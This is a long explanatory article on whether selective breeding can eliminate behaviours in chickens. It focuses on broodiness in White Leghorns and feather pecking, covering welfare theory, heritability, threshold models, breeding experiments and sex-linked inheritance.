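# Can selective breeding eliminate a behaviour? Broodiness and feather pecking in poultry

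## What it would mean to breed a behaviour away

Selective breeding means choosing which animals become the parents of the next generation. People have bred domestic chickens, which descend from the red junglefowl, for thousands of years, most recently for eggs and meat. Chickens now grow and lay very differently from junglefowl, but they still perch, bathe in dust and look for a nest. Some other behaviours have changed a great deal. White Leghorn hens almost never show incubation behaviour (broodiness), in which a hen stops laying, sits persistently on eggs, clucks and defends the nest. Feather pecking is non-aggressive pecking at other birds' plumage that, at its worst, pulls feathers out. In selection experiments, researchers have greatly reduced or increased it within a few generations.

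Whether changes like these eliminate a behaviour depends partly on genetics and partly on what the hen wants. This matters for welfare because a cage that prevents a behaviour may affect only hens that are trying to perform it.

### The disagreement

The welfare argument goes back to the Brambell committee, which the British government set up after Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* (1964) caused a public outcry over factory farming. According to *Why It Is Important to Understand Animal Behavior* (Mench, 1998), the committee concluded in 1965 that animals have behavioural needs that barren housing cannot satisfy, and that failing to meet these needs probably causes suffering. In an appendix to the committee's report, the zoologist W. H. Thorpe argued that animals fare best when their activities most closely resemble those of free-ranging members of their species. A similar idea appears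 in the Five Freedoms, a widely used welfare standard from 1979, whose 1993 wording includes the freedom to express normal behaviour (RSPCA Australia, *What are the Five Freedoms of animal welfare?*).

Appleby and Hughes (1991), in *Welfare of laying hens in cages and alternative systems*, applied this standard to egg production. They judged conventional cages less likely than other systems to allow freedom of movement and most normal patterns of behaviour. The alternatives carried risks of disease, aggression from dominant birds, and cannibalism, which is pecking that wounds another bird's skin or flesh. They also thought genetic selection was less likely to relieve the problems of cages than those of the alternatives. A plausible reason is that breeders can count the injuries hens do to one another much more easily than they can measure what a caged hen misses.

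Craig and Swanson (1994), in *Welfare perspectives on hens kept for egg-production*, discussed genetic selection as a way to reduce welfare problems. William Muir and James Craig (1998) reported a strong form of the argument, that breeders could remove almost any behaviour hens no longer need, and that hens without the behaviour would not be frustrated at being unable to perform it. *Genetic selection for poultry behaviour*, a review, lists fear, dominance ability and socio-sexual behaviour among the traits that are extremely sensitive to selection. That sensitivity shows that breeders can change these traits, but not that they can eliminate a behaviour and the hen's motivation to perform it.

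A hen in a heated shed with no predators no longer needs to perch to survive the night, but she may still be inclined to. Marian Dawkins, a biologist who has studied animal choices, has argued that animals work hardest for whatever secures their fitness, or whatever they perceive as securing it. Mench concludes from this that domestic animals may go on behaving in ways their evolutionary history shaped, even where the behaviour is useless or harmful in captivity. So removing a useless behaviour still requires somebody to select against it, or against something genetically tied to it.

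Thorpe's position is also open to an objection that David Fraser made in 1989, as Mench reports. Fraser considered three behaviours of pigs: piglets give distress calls when they lose contact with their mother, sows build nests before they give birth, and pigs wallow when they are hot. Giving a piglet more occasion for distress calls does not improve its welfare. A wallow does little for a sow in a cool building, while nesting material might do her a great deal of good. All three behaviours are normal, so one has to know what causes an animal to perform a behaviour before deciding whether its loss is a harm.

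### The claim that behaviour persists

The standard statement about domestication comes from Price (1984), in *Behavioral aspects of animal domestication*, who wrote that "domestication has influenced the quantitative rather than qualitative nature of the response". Domestic animals, in other words, do the same things as their wild relatives, but more or less often, or more or less readily. Where a behaviour seems to have disappeared, Price held that the usual explanation is "a heightening of response thresholds above normal levels of stimulation". (Mench, citing Price, has the two adjectives the wrong way round, but explains the idea correctly as a change in frequency and not an elimination.)

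In 1988, Barry Hughes and Ian Duncan argued that performing some behaviours matters to an animal regardless of what the behaviours achieve. On that view, a hen given a finished nest may still be frustrated at not having built it.

As recently as July 2025, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, an assessment of animals on fur farms, stated that domestication typically changes the thresholds for triggering behaviour rather than the species' fundamental behaviour. Domestic pigs and chickens are less active, less vigilant and more tolerant of strangers than their wild counterparts, but chickens are still strongly motivated to perch and dustbathe, and pigs to build nests. The assessment also cites an experiment in which Agnvall and colleagues selected red junglefowl for reduced fear of humans. The birds became calmer, more socially tolerant and less exploratory,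 but their basic motivation to perch and dustbathe did not change.

That experiment is good evidence that perching and dustbathing do not disappear as a by-product of tameness. It is weak evidence that they *cannot* disappear, because Agnvall and colleagues were not selecting against them. Price's generalisation has the same limitation, since it is qualified by "usually" and describes only what domestication has done so far. Most domestication never involved selecting against one particular behaviour for twenty generations, as a breeder could.

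Price described domestication as including both genetic change over generations and developmental changes that captivity causes anew in every generation. A farm hen may therefore differ from a junglefowl in the forest because of how she grew up, so comparing the two is not enough to show that her genes have changed.

### Motivation, need and threshold

Motivation is the internal state that makes an animal ready to perform a behaviour or to work for the chance to do so. Its causes are both internal and external. Wallowing depends mainly on heat, while a hungry animal's search for food depends mainly on the animal's internal state. Mench explains that mating depends on both. Hormones prepare the animal to mate, the season and surroundings affect those hormones, and each partner's courtship then changes the other's hormones and behaviour.

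A behavioural need is a behaviour the animal is motivated to perform for its own sake, so preventing it causes frustration even when the animal already has the behaviour's usual result. In *Recognizing behavioral needs*, Friend (1989) described needs as behaviours driven largely by internal stimuli, and wrote that preventing them for long may compromise welfare. The best sign of such a drive is a behaviour that appears without any external prompt. For example, hens in cages without litter go through the motions of dustbathing on bare wire, in short and somewhat abnormal episodes. Ethologists call this a vacuum activity.

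Per Jensen and Frederick Toates argued in 1993 that separating needs from non-needs is almost impossible, because internal and external stimuli both contribute even to seemingly simple behaviours, in proportions that vary with circumstances. Mench gives the example of people eating a tempting dessert after a very filling meal. Jensen and Toates concluded that listing a species' needs is futile and that needs depend on the situation. This is a serious objection to any fixed catalogue of what hens must have. It is a weaker objection to asking whether particular hens in particular housing are still motivated to do a particular thing, which is the question that matters for selective breeding.

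The threshold is the level of internal and external stimulation at which a behaviour appears. Suppose a warm clutch of eggs and a few days' sitting were enough to make a junglefowl hen broody, but a farm hen needed twice as much stimulation. If the farm never supplies more than the junglefowl hen needs, the farm hen never broods and looks like a hen that has lost the ability. Selection can raise a threshold in this way without removing the capacity, which is the situation Price had in mind.

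### How selection moves an average

Selection can only work on differences between birds, and only on the part of those differences that parents pass on. Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population and environment, that is due to additive genetic differences, meaning the effects of genes that simply add up and so pass predictably from parent to offspring. The expected response to one generation of selection is

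R = h²S

where S, the selection differential, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole flock, and R is the change in the average from one generation to the next.

Suppose the hens in a flock average 2 bouts of feather pecking an hour, where a bout is a continuous series of pecks by one hen at the same part of the same bird. If the breeder picks parents that average 1, S is 1 − 2 = −1. With a heritability of 0.2, R is 0.2 × −1 = −0.2, so the offspring should average 1.8 bouts an hour, which is a fifth of their parents' improvement over the flock. The rest of that improvement came from things the parents do not reliably pass on, such as their rearing, their penmates and luck on the day of observation.

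A breeder can also use the equation to estimate heritability from the results of selection. *Selection Response*, a textbook chapter from Iowa State University, cites a 1963 definition of heritability as "the fraction of the selection differential expected to be gained". If the breeder chooses parents 1 bout below the average and the average then falls by 0.2 bouts, the realised heritability is 0.2 divided by 1, or 0.2.

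With heritability still at 0.2, choosing parents that peck one bout an hour less than the flock average would bring the average from 2 to zero in ten generations, but no such parents exist once the average falls below one bout an hour, because a bird can't peck at a negative rate. It is more realistic to suppose that the chosen parents peck at half the flock's rate each time. The average then drops by a tenth per generation, from 2 to 1.8, 1.62, 1.46 and so on, and is about 0.7 after ten generations. It never reaches zero, so even a very large fall in the rate of pecking is not yet an elimination.

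*Heritability in the genomics era* (Visscher, Hill and Wray, 2008) describes heritability as a population parameter. It measures where the differences in a population come from, though it is often misread as a measure of how innate a behaviour is. If every hen in a flock perches every night, there is no variation in whether hens perch, and so no meaningful heritability, however deeply the habit is rooted in junglefowl ancestry. A behaviour that all hens show to about the same degree may survive only because breeders have no differences to select on.

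### When the behaviour is all or nothing

Incubation doesn't fit the pecking example well, since a hen either goes broody or she doesn't. Geneticists use the liability-threshold model for such traits. *How do stochastic processes and genetic threshold effects explain incomplete penetrance* traces it to Sewall Wright, who proposed it in 1934 to explain extra toes in guinea pigs. The animals within each of his inbred strains were nearly identical genetically, yet some had the extra toe and others did not, in proportions that differed between strains. Wright argued that a strain's genes set a predisposition, while the environment in the womb and chance determined which individuals developed the toe.

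In the modern version, every animal has a liability, a hidden quantity that adds together all the genetic and environmental influences on the trait and varies smoothly across the population. An animal shows the trait when its liability is above a certain point. Geneticists also call that point a threshold, but "cut-off" avoids confusion with the ethologist's threshold. The two ideas are closely related, because a hen that needs more stimulation than usual before she sits has a low liability to sit.

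If liabilities follow the bell-shaped normal curve and the cut-off lies one standard deviation above the flock's average, about 16% of hens go broody. The figure is 2.3% at two standard deviations, a little over 1 in 1,000 at three, and about 3 in 100,000 at four. A breeder with 1,000 hens and a cut-off four standard deviations above the average will very probably never see a broody hen. Yet those hens can vary in liability as much as hens in a flock where half go broody. *Season-specific genetic variation underlies early-life migration in a partially migratory bird*, a 2024 study that applies the model to migration, calls such variation "cryptic".

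Any genes for broodiness that remain once no hen in the flock sits will tend to stay. A breeder who records only sitting cannot distinguish a hen just below the threshold for sitting from one far below it, so the selection differential is zero and selection on that record stops.

Hidden variation can reappear if conditions change. Suppose some treatment, such as a hormone or a long spell with a full nest, raises every hen's liability by two standard deviations. The cut-off that was four above the average is now two above it, and about 23 hens in the 1,000 go broody, although their genes have not changed. The fast disappearance of a behaviour therefore does not prove deep genetic change. Peter Berthold and colleagues reported in 1990 that three to six generations of selection turned a population of blackcaps, a small warbler in which some birds migrate and others stay, into one that wholly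 migrated or wholly stayed. That speed is unsurprising under the model, because selection only has to move the average far enough to one side of the cut-off.

### Four ways for a behaviour to disappear

A hen that never performs a behaviour may be in any of four conditions, which an observer at the cage could not tell apart.

*The trigger is absent.* If the cage floor slopes so that eggs roll away as soon as the hen lays them, she has nothing to sit on, even though she may still have the genes for broodiness.

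*The threshold has risen.* The hen has eggs and a nest but does not go broody, although a stronger or longer stimulus would still make her do so. Price explains most apparent losses of behaviour this way. His explanation is compatible with much of what Craig and Swanson wanted, and both sides could be describing the same bird, because a hen whose threshold is far above any stimulus on the farm may feel no frustration there.

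*The motivation has gone.* The strong claim is that no eggs, hormones or length of time will make the hen want to sit. Even then, a behaviour can benefit a hen that has no wish to perform it. Mench notes that caged hens with raised perches have stronger leg and wing bones than those without. A hen bred to have no interest in perching would not be frustrated by the lack of a perch, but she would still have weaker bones.

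*The hen keeps the motivation but expresses it in another behaviour.* A breeder who counts only pecks at feathers would count a hen that had switched from feather pecking to pacing as a success. Such a switch is even easier to miss when breeders select on a consequence of the behaviour, as researchers at Purdue University did when they selected whole cages of hens for survival.

Experiments can separate these conditions, because each predicts something different when the experimenter changes what the hen has.

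| Condition | With the ordinary trigger | With a much stronger trigger or hormones | When she must work for the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger absent | The behaviour appears at about the ancestral rate | It appears | She works if the drive is internal; otherwise perhaps only once the trigger is there |
| Threshold risen | Little or nothing happens | It appears | She works little, and more once stimulated |
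| Motivation gone | Nothing happens | Nothing happens, or only fragments of the movement | She does not work |
| Another outlet | It may appear while the substitute declines | It appears | She works hard |

The last column relies on a method Dawkins proposed in *Behavioural deprivation* (1988), which measures how much a behaviour matters to an animal by how hard it will work for the chance to perform it. A hen may have to peck a key or push through a barrier to reach a nest box or a dustbath, and the experimenter compares her effort with the effort she will make for food. Testing hens' preferences is worthwhile because people can misjudge them. The Brambell committee recommended rectangular metal mesh for cage floors because it thought fine chicken wire uncomfortable to grip. Hughes and Black gave hens the choice in 1973, and the birds preferred the chicken wire, which turned out to support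 their feet best.

None of these tests is conclusive. It is hardest to distinguish a very high threshold from no motivation at all. A single broody hen shows that the line still has the capacity, but a hundred failures to produce one may only mean that nobody has found the right stimulus. To be confident that the motivation has gone, researchers need several kinds of negative result together: strong triggers and hormones have no effect, the hen won't work for the chance to brood, and she shows no vacuum activity or substitute behaviour.

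Substitute behaviours are also hard to interpret. Stereotypies, repetitive movements such as pacing, often seem to arise from frustrated motivation, but Mench found no consistent link between them and other measures of poor welfare. Some continue after the animal moves to a richer environment, and Georgia Mason suggested in 1991 that these may be "scars" of past experience. A hen's pacing may therefore come from frustration in her current cage or an earlier one. For that reason, and because captivity affects how each generation develops, the most informative comparisons use selected and unselected birds from the same founders, hatched together and reared in the same pens.

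## How incubation disappeared from White Leghorn hens

The White Leghorn, a white-egg breed of the Mediterranean group, is the usual example of a chicken that has lost a behaviour through breeding. *Spatiotemporal Expression Inversion of CYP11A1 in the HPO Axis* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard account, that decades of intensive selection eliminated broodiness from commercial layers such as the White Leghorn. For much of that time, though, most laying hens lived in cages where they could not have sat on eggs. Judging the claim therefore requires knowing how Leghorns behave when they have a nest of eggs, and what makes any hen broody.

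### What makes a hen broody

A hen goes broody only after she has started laying. Long days prompt the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, to release a hormone that makes the pituitary gland just below it secrete luteinising hormone and follicle-stimulating hormone. These keep the ovary producing yolks. As the follicles around the yolks mature, they release the steroid hormones oestrogen and progesterone. *Genetic loci inherited from hens lacking maternal behaviour* (Basheer, Haley and colleagues, 2015) describes exposure to these steroids as a prerequisite for incubation. The steroids prepare the hen to respond to a nest, but she can lay for months in that state without sitting on her eggs.

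The rest of the stimulus comes from the hen's surroundings. A nest, eggs and warm weather all encourage incubation, and the touch of the eggs against her breast is especially important. In response, the hypothalamus releases vasoactive intestinal peptide, a small signalling molecule that makes the pituitary release prolactin.

Prolactin keeps the hen on the nest and stops her laying. As it rises, luteinising hormone falls, which causes the ovary and oviduct to shrink and steroid hormone levels to drop, and the hen stops producing eggs. Contact with the eggs while she sits keeps her prolactin high, which in turn keeps her sitting for as long as the eggs are there. She turns them and retrieves any that roll out. She also eats less, and her body temperature rises. *Pituitary transcriptome profile from laying period to incubation period* reports that prolactin drops steeply once the chicks hatch,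 while luteinising hormone and oestradiol, a form of oestrogen, gradually recover. The hen can then start laying again.

By the 1930s, researchers had direct evidence of prolactin's part in broodiness. Prolactin stimulates a pigeon's crop, which produces a milky food for its young, so the crop can be used to test for the hormone. W. H. Burrows and T. C. Byerly, at the US government's agricultural research centre in Beltsville, Maryland, implanted chicken pituitaries over the crop glands of young pigeons. They found that pituitaries from broody hens contained much more prolactin than those from laying hens (Byerly and Burrows, 1936, *Studies of Prolactin in the Fowl Pituitary*).

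The sequence has so many steps that a hen could fail to sit for several reasons. Her brain might respond weakly to eggs, for example, or her pituitary might release too little prolactin. In principle, a hen could also sit but carry on laying. A breeder who wants more eggs has a strong reason to select against the pause in laying, but no particular reason to care whether the hen sits.

### What a broody hen costs

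Wild junglefowl lay 10 to 15 eggs a year and modern layers about 300, by the figures that Basheer and colleagues give. They add that 300 would be impossible if the hens showed any sign of incubation, which is a little too strong. A broody spell lasts three to four weeks, and sometimes longer, according to Hubbard's *Broodiness*, a 2018 bulletin from a company that breeds meat chickens. A hen that lays 300 eggs a year lays about 0.82 a day, so a spell of four weeks costs

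28 × 0.82 ≈ 23 eggs

and leaves her with about 277. The trouble is that hens of broody breeds may go through several spells a year. Four of them would cost 92 eggs, nearly a third of the total. Not all of the difference between junglefowl and layers comes from incubation, since wild hens also have a breeding season, a poorer diet and chicks to look after.

Broodiness reduced egg laying enough for early twentieth-century farmers to notice. Investigators at Beltsville studied pullets (hens in their first laying year) of the Rhode Island Red, an American breed that lays brown eggs. They found that pullets that went broody laid about two dozen fewer eggs that year than those that did not. *Only hens that do not go broody for breeders*, a newspaper article that reported the finding, advised farmers to cull the broody hens in such flocks and breed only from the others.

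A farmer can also get more eggs without changing the hen, by collecting them. Birds generally stop laying once enough eggs have built up in the nest, about 10 to 20 for a hen. *Effects of Observed Incubation Behavior on Egg Production in Laying Hens* (Yonetani, Nagano and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier studies in which females went on laying if somebody took an egg away each day, and started again if they lost the whole clutch. Collecting eggs therefore delays broodiness in any flock. Basheer and colleagues describe selection against incubation as selection for a very long clutch. The breeder wants a hen that keeps laying as though her clutch were never complete, even when nobody has taken the eggs.

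### Artificial incubation and culling

Before people could hatch eggs without hens, a hen that would not sit usually left no chicks. Basheer and colleagues write that a gene that prevented sitting would have been "effectively lethal" in a flock that hatched its own eggs. An owner could put a non-sitting hen's eggs under a broody hen, but then the farm still needed broody hens.

Artificial incubation allowed eggs to hatch without a broody hen. The Egyptians, and after them the Chinese, were hatching eggs on a large scale at least 3,000 years ago, and the technology spread to Italy, France and Britain during the Renaissance. Basheer and colleagues believe that non-sitting breeds could not have developed without it. This is plausible, but it explains only how non-sitting hens could have descendants. For such hens to become the norm in a breed, people had to select them, either by getting rid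 of broody hens or by breeding from the hens that laid most. It is unclear how much each practice contributed among the Leghorn's ancestors.

Both practices are better documented from the early twentieth century, when American experiment stations took up the problem. *Broodiness inherited*, another newspaper article, reported that hens in every breed differed greatly in how often they went broody, and that poultrymen weeded out the frequent sitters to avoid passing on the tendency.

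The Massachusetts Agricultural Experiment Station studied this for years in Rhode Island Reds. *Broodiness in domestic fowl* (Goodale, Sanborn and White, 1920) presents the station's data on how the breed inherits broodiness. Before selection began, the average hen in the flock went broody several times a year. After five years of strict selection, she did so less than once a year, according to *Lessen Broodiness of Hens*, a newspaper summary of the work. The change was rapid, since five years allows at most five generations. But selection had not eliminated broodiness, because an average below one can still include many hens that go broody every year.

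A before-and-after comparison of one flock also cannot rule out other causes, such as better feeding or quicker removal of eggs. The station's later work makes these less likely to be the main cause. *Characteristics of non-broody and intense broody lines of Rhode Island Reds* (Hays, 1933) describes two lines of the same breed, one bred to be non-broody and the other to be intensely broody. Changes in husbandry that affect a whole station cannot easily explain such a difference.

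The Massachusetts workers also found why broodiness is hard to select against. Some hens that did not go broody as pullets did so in their second or third laying year, so a breeder who relied on first-year records would keep some of these birds. Hens with only a slight tendency to broodiness produced about the same proportion of broody daughters as hens with none, which suggested that the two groups were genetically alike. The workers distinguished four genetic types of non-broody hen but only one broody type, so hens could apparently fail to sit for different genetic reasons. Cocks do not incubate, so a breeder has to judge them by their female relatives.

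Very broody pullets tended to lay relatively few eggs even between their broody periods. Selection for egg numbers would therefore have worked against them both for the eggs they missed while broody and for the fewer they laid in between, without anyone recording which hens sat. Goodale and Hays treated broodiness as one of five traits that affect a hen's yearly total, along with how early she begins to lay, how intensively she lays, whether she pauses in winter and how late in the year she continues. The station was also selecting on some of these other traits. *Yearly Egg Laying Period* reported that Goodale had lengthened the flock's laying year by an average of 58 days by breeding from pullets that began early. The Massachusetts flock is thus good evidence that broodiness responds to selection, but it does not show how much broodiness would have fallen under selection for egg numbers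 alone.

By 1936 Byerly and Burrows could treat White Leghorns and Rhode Island Reds as non-broody breeds, because few birds of either went broody in the Beltsville flocks. They called the incidence of broodiness "low" and allowed that some of their supposedly non-broody birds might carry the tendency. Crossbred hens at the same centre often went broody, so it is unlikely that conditions there were simply unsuitable for incubation.

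### What cages do to any hen

Cages complicate the later history because they also inhibit incubation. A caged hen may have the steroids she needs, but she has no nest and her eggs roll away down the sloping floor, so she never has the clutch that would raise her prolactin. Basheer and colleagues note that removing eggs from the nest, or letting them roll away, inhibits incubation. This is true of hens with a strong tendency to sit as well as of Leghorns.

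Researchers routinely prevent broodiness by denying hens a nest or eggs. Silkies are an ornamental breed well known for broodiness, and Yonetani and colleagues needed one that had not yet begun to incubate, so they kept her in a cage with an egg trap until the experiment started. Dunn, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Hypothalamic Agouti-Related Peptide mRNA is Elevated During Natural and Stress-Induced Anorexia*, used a similar method in a study of 24 hens from a cross that readily goes broody. Twelve had a nest box, nesting material and a clutch of eggs. The other twelve lived in otherwise identical pens with the nest box turned upside down, so that they could not get in and would keep laying as controls.

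The absence of recorded broodiness in a caged flock is therefore almost no evidence about the hens' genes. Caging also weakens selection against broodiness, because a strong tendency to incubate does not reduce a hen's egg production if she cannot sit. Any genes for incubation that layers still carried when the industry moved to cages could even have become more common by chance.

### Leghorns with nests and eggs

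To find out whether Leghorns have changed genetically, researchers have to give them everything that makes other hens sit on eggs. The Roslin Institute, an animal research centre in Scotland, has done this at least twice.

In Basheer and colleagues' study, the hens grew up in floor pens with 8 hours of light a day. At 16 weeks they moved to pens measuring 4 metres by 1 metre, each holding six or seven birds, and the researchers increased the light to 16 hours a day to bring them into lay. The nest boxes contained wood shavings and hard-boiled eggs. Staff removed fresh eggs but left the boiled ones so that the hens always had something to sit on. Every day they looked for hens that stayed on the nest when challenged, raised their feathers and clucked. A hen that did this for two consecutive days counted as incubating. Observation continued until the birds were about a year old, which matters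 because the crossbred hens in the study that went broody took between 61 and 140 days to start.

None of the White Leghorns incubated. Of the Silkies, 90.5% did.

Romanov, Talbot and colleagues (2002), in *Genetic control of incubation behavior in the domestic hen*, had already obtained a similar result with a different broody breed. They also used floor pens and nests with hard-boiled eggs. They lengthened the day to start a 28-week laying cycle, and put hens that did not go broody through a second cycle. Of the 28 Bantams, a small type of chicken, 22 incubated (78.6%), while none of the 28 White Leghorns did.

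The Bantams and Silkies show that the pens, lights and boiled eggs were enough to make a susceptible hen broody, so the Leghorns' failure to sit cannot be due to a missing nest or missing eggs. The second laying cycle also partly addresses the problem that the Massachusetts workers found with first-year records. The difference between the breeds in these pens must be largely genetic.

How close the Leghorns' true rate of broodiness is to zero is less certain. If 10% of Leghorns would go broody under these conditions, a random sample of 28 would still contain no broody hens about one time in twenty (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05). Romanov and colleagues' result is strong evidence against a rate much above 10%, but not against a rate of 2% or 3%. The later test, which also found no broody Leghorns, adds to the evidence, though perhaps less than a fresh sample of the breed would, because its birds came from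 a flock kept by Roslin and may be closely related to those in the earlier test.

The liability model suggests that the genetic shift was large. 78.6% of Bantams went broody, which puts the threshold for incubation about 0.8 standard deviations below the Bantam average. If at most 10% of Leghorns would go broody, the threshold is at least 1.3 standard deviations above the Leghorn average. Assuming that liability varies equally in both breeds, their averages differ by at least 2.1 standard deviations, and possibly by far more.

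The tests also did not apply every stimulus that might induce incubation. Basheer and colleagues list high temperature among the factors that encourage it, but they kept their pens between 18 and 23 °C. They also scored some of their crossbred hens as partly broody, meaning that the hen clucked or raised her feathers but did not sit persistently. The 0% for Leghorns refers only to complete incubation, so it does not rule out partial broodiness.

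### Hens on commercial farms

Roslin's Leghorns are a research line, whereas the birds on farms are mostly hybrids. The Roslin Institute's *White Leghorn*, a description of the line, states that breeders have used White Leghorns to create productive commercial hybrids, and that Roslin recently crossed its own line with one such hybrid, the Lohmann LSL. Commercial white layers should therefore resemble the Leghorns in the tests, and few of them are likely to go broody.

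Yonetani and colleagues observed incubation in 9 of 129 white layers of a commercial Japanese breed, or 7.0%. They kept the hens loose on the bedded floor of a barn, 68 in 2019 and 61 in 2020, and the proportion that incubated was nearly the same in each year. The hens were 510 days old at the start and laying almost daily. Twice a week for three weeks, the researchers watched them for an hour just before the daily egg collection. They looked for hens that gathered eggs under the breast with the beak and then sat on them, and classed a hen as incubating if she did so more than twice.

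A hen found on eggs at eleven in the morning may not be broody, so the researchers then moved the nine hens into individual pens with their eggs and filmed them. They lost one hen's recording to a camera failure. The other eight sat on eggs for an average of 2,072 minutes over four days, or more than eight and a half hours a day. Eight hens from the same flocks that had not met the standard averaged 21 minutes over the four days. The sitting hens also gathered bedding into a nest and lost their breast feathers, as broody hens do.

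The researchers followed four of the sitters for 27 days, alongside one Silkie.

| Hen | Average time on eggs per day | Eggs laid |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial hen D102 | 14.9 hours | 20 |
| Commercial hen D146 | 11.5 hours | 28 |
| Commercial hen D185 | 6.8 hours | 25 |
| Commercial hen D198 | 11.5 hours | 25 |
| Silkie | 14.3 hours | 17 |

The Silkie stopped laying on day 17 and then spent more time on the eggs. The commercial hens kept laying throughout, although by the end they had far more eggs than would normally make a hen stop. One of them sat longer than the Silkie. She also laid the fewest eggs of the four, but with so few birds, this could easily be chance.

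In these hens, sitting no longer came with the shutdown of the ovary. This would be expected if breeders had selected for eggs and ignored sitting, since a hen that sits for eleven hours a day and still lays looks like an excellent layer in the records. Because they kept laying, the hens were not broody in the full sense. Yonetani and colleagues did not measure clucking, nest defence or hormones, so it is unknown whether the sitters had raised prolactin and ovaries that did not respond to it, or sat for some other reason.

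The 7% is not a reliable figure for white layers in general, because it comes from one breed in one barn. Yonetani and colleagues point out that commercial layers usually descend from three or four breeds, some of which may have been broodier than others. Their three weeks of observation could also have missed hens that were slow to start. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not contradict the Roslin results. At a true rate of 7%, a sample of 28 hens would contain no sitters about one time in eight, and the Roslin staff used a stricter definition. The figure is still evidence against the view that selection has removed every part of incubation from commercial white hens.

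Yonetani and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had looked for incubation in loose-housed commercial layers, although people often describe the behaviour as gone. It is less certain how much broodiness remains in brown layers. Many of them descend partly from Rhode Island Reds, a breed in which broodiness was common until breeders selected against it. Brown layers may therefore retain more of it than white hens, but this is inferred from their ancestry rather than from measured rates.

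According to Hubbard's bulletin on the parents of meat chickens, selection has reduced broodiness in these birds, but the physiological mechanisms remain and can still be triggered, for example by excessive heat. This usually happens soon after peak production, and the hen's laying then falls quickly. Meat-type hens descend from different lines than brown layers, and their breeders have selected mainly for growth, so these hens are a poor guide to how often brown layers go broody.

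More hens now have some opportunity to sit on eggs. The Poultry Site's *Research looks at laying hens best adapted to cage-free housing* (2025) reported that cage-free housing supplied about 40% of eggs in US grocery stores in early 2024. But many commercial nest boxes have sloping floors that roll the eggs onto a collection belt, so a hen may find eggs to sit on only where others have laid on the litter. A low rate of broodiness on such farms could still be due in large part to the equipment. To measure how much broodiness remains in commercial strains, researchers would have to leave eggs in the nests for months, as Roslin did, and record sitting and laying separately for each hen.

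## Testing what White Leghorns still carry with crosses and hormones

A White Leghorn that won't sit on eggs may lack something that sitting requires, or she may have everything it requires but also carry genes that suppress it. Crosses with other breeds can help show which is true. If she lacks a working version of some gene, a mate from another breed can supply one, and her daughters may sit. If she carries a strong suppressor, her daughters will inherit it and may not sit. Hormone injections test the hen herself by giving her a signal her body may no longer produce.

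### Crosses between breeds that do not sit

In the 1860s Charles Darwin collected reports from poultry keepers who had crossed two non-sitting breeds and produced daughters that sat. One keeper had mated a Spanish cock with a Silver-pencilled Hamburgh hen, and seven of the eight hens in the two broods were determined sitters. Another had raised good sitters from Pencilled Hamburghs and Polish fowls. Darwin himself crossed a Spanish cock with a Polish hen. The daughters showed no inclination to sit at first, but the only one he kept sat well in her third year and reared a brood. He called this reversion, the return of an ancestral trait that both parent breeds had lost.

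Crossing two non-sitting breeds could produce broody hens if broodiness requires at least one working copy of each of two genes, A and C. A breed that has lost A will not sit, and neither will one that has lost C, but their daughters get a working A from one parent and a working C from the other, so they can go broody. *The Inheritance of Productivity in Farm Live Stock*, an older review, gives a two-gene account of this kind. Darwin's reports are still weak evidence, because a keeper is more likely to write to a poultry journal about a surprising sitter than about a hen that behaved like her parents. Darwin also knew of a Spanish and Polish cross that had not sat, and he cited rare cases of purebred Spanish and Polish hens sitting, so the parent breeds had not lost the behaviour completely.

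None of those crosses involved White Leghorns. C. C. Hurst crossed White Leghorns with Houdans, a French non-sitting breed, and reported in 1905 that none of the first-generation (F1) hens went broody. When he crossed a Black Hamburgh with a broody breed, the Buff Cochin, all the F1 pullets went broody. *Genetic Studies in Poultry. II. Inheritance of Egg-Colour and Broodiness* (Punnett and Bailey, 1920) includes both results and adds a larger test of Darwin's idea. Over ten years, Punnett and Bailey observed more than 200 hens from complicated crosses between three non-sitting breeds, the Pencilled Hamburgh, the Sebright and the Brown Leghorn, and none showed any sign of broodiness. A Japanese experiment of 1955 paired White Leghorn cocks with hens from a non-broody strain of Barred Plymouth Rocks, and none of the 29 daughters went broody.

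So the non-sitting breeds in these later crosses had probably lost the same thing, or at least one breed in each cross carried a suppressor that works in a single copy. Punnett and Bailey suspected a suppressor in the Hamburgh. They had crossed Hamburghs and Brown Leghorns with the Langshan, a broody breed. The Leghorn crosses produced broody F1 hens, and 27 of the 82 hens in the F2 (the offspring of two F1 birds) went broody. The Hamburgh cross produced only three F1 hens. Two showed slight signs of broodiness, and the third showed none in three seasons. Only 4 of the 38 F2 hens from this cross went broody. Punnett and Bailey kept most birds for only one laying year, so all these counts are probably too low, but that should affect both crosses about equally.

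They also noted in a footnote that broody hens were well known to occur among White Leghorns. They blamed past crosses with broody breeds, after which breeders rejected the broody hens but kept cocks that carried the tendency. White Leghorns in 1920 were evidently less uniform than the Roslin line, in which researchers have not found a broody hen.

### Is broodiness on the Z chromosome?

For much of the twentieth century, geneticists disagreed about whether a major gene for broodiness lay on a sex chromosome. *Inheritance of broodiness in the domestic fowl* (Romanov, Talbot and colleagues, 1999) lists several authors who thought so and one, Hays, who had found no sign of it in Rhode Island Reds. In *Body Growth, Egg Production, Broodiness, Age at First Egg and Egg Size*, Saeki and Inoue (1979) provided some of the evidence in favour by crossing red junglefowl and White Leghorns in both directions,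 but they kept the hens in cages, where it is hard to tell whether a hen will sit. The idea still had some biological appeal, because the gene for the prolactin receptor, the protein through which cells respond to prolactin, is on the Z sex chromosome.

In birds, the mother's chromosome determines the sex of the chick. A cock has two Z chromosomes, and a hen has one Z and one W. Every chick gets a Z from its father. It is male if it also gets its mother's Z and female if it gets her W. A hen therefore gets her only Z from her father and inherits none of the genes on her mother's Z.

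This gives precise predictions if we assume that one gene on the Z chromosome determines whether a hen can go broody, and that hens with the broody version sit as often as the Bantams did in the Roslin pens (22 of 28, or 78.6%).

- With a White Leghorn father and a Bantam mother, every daughter has a Leghorn Z, so none should sit.
- With a Bantam father and a White Leghorn mother, every daughter has a Bantam Z, so 78.6% should sit.
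- A son of a Leghorn father and a Bantam mother has one Z from each breed. If he mates with Leghorn hens, half his daughters get the Bantam Z, so half of 78.6%, or 39.3%, should sit.

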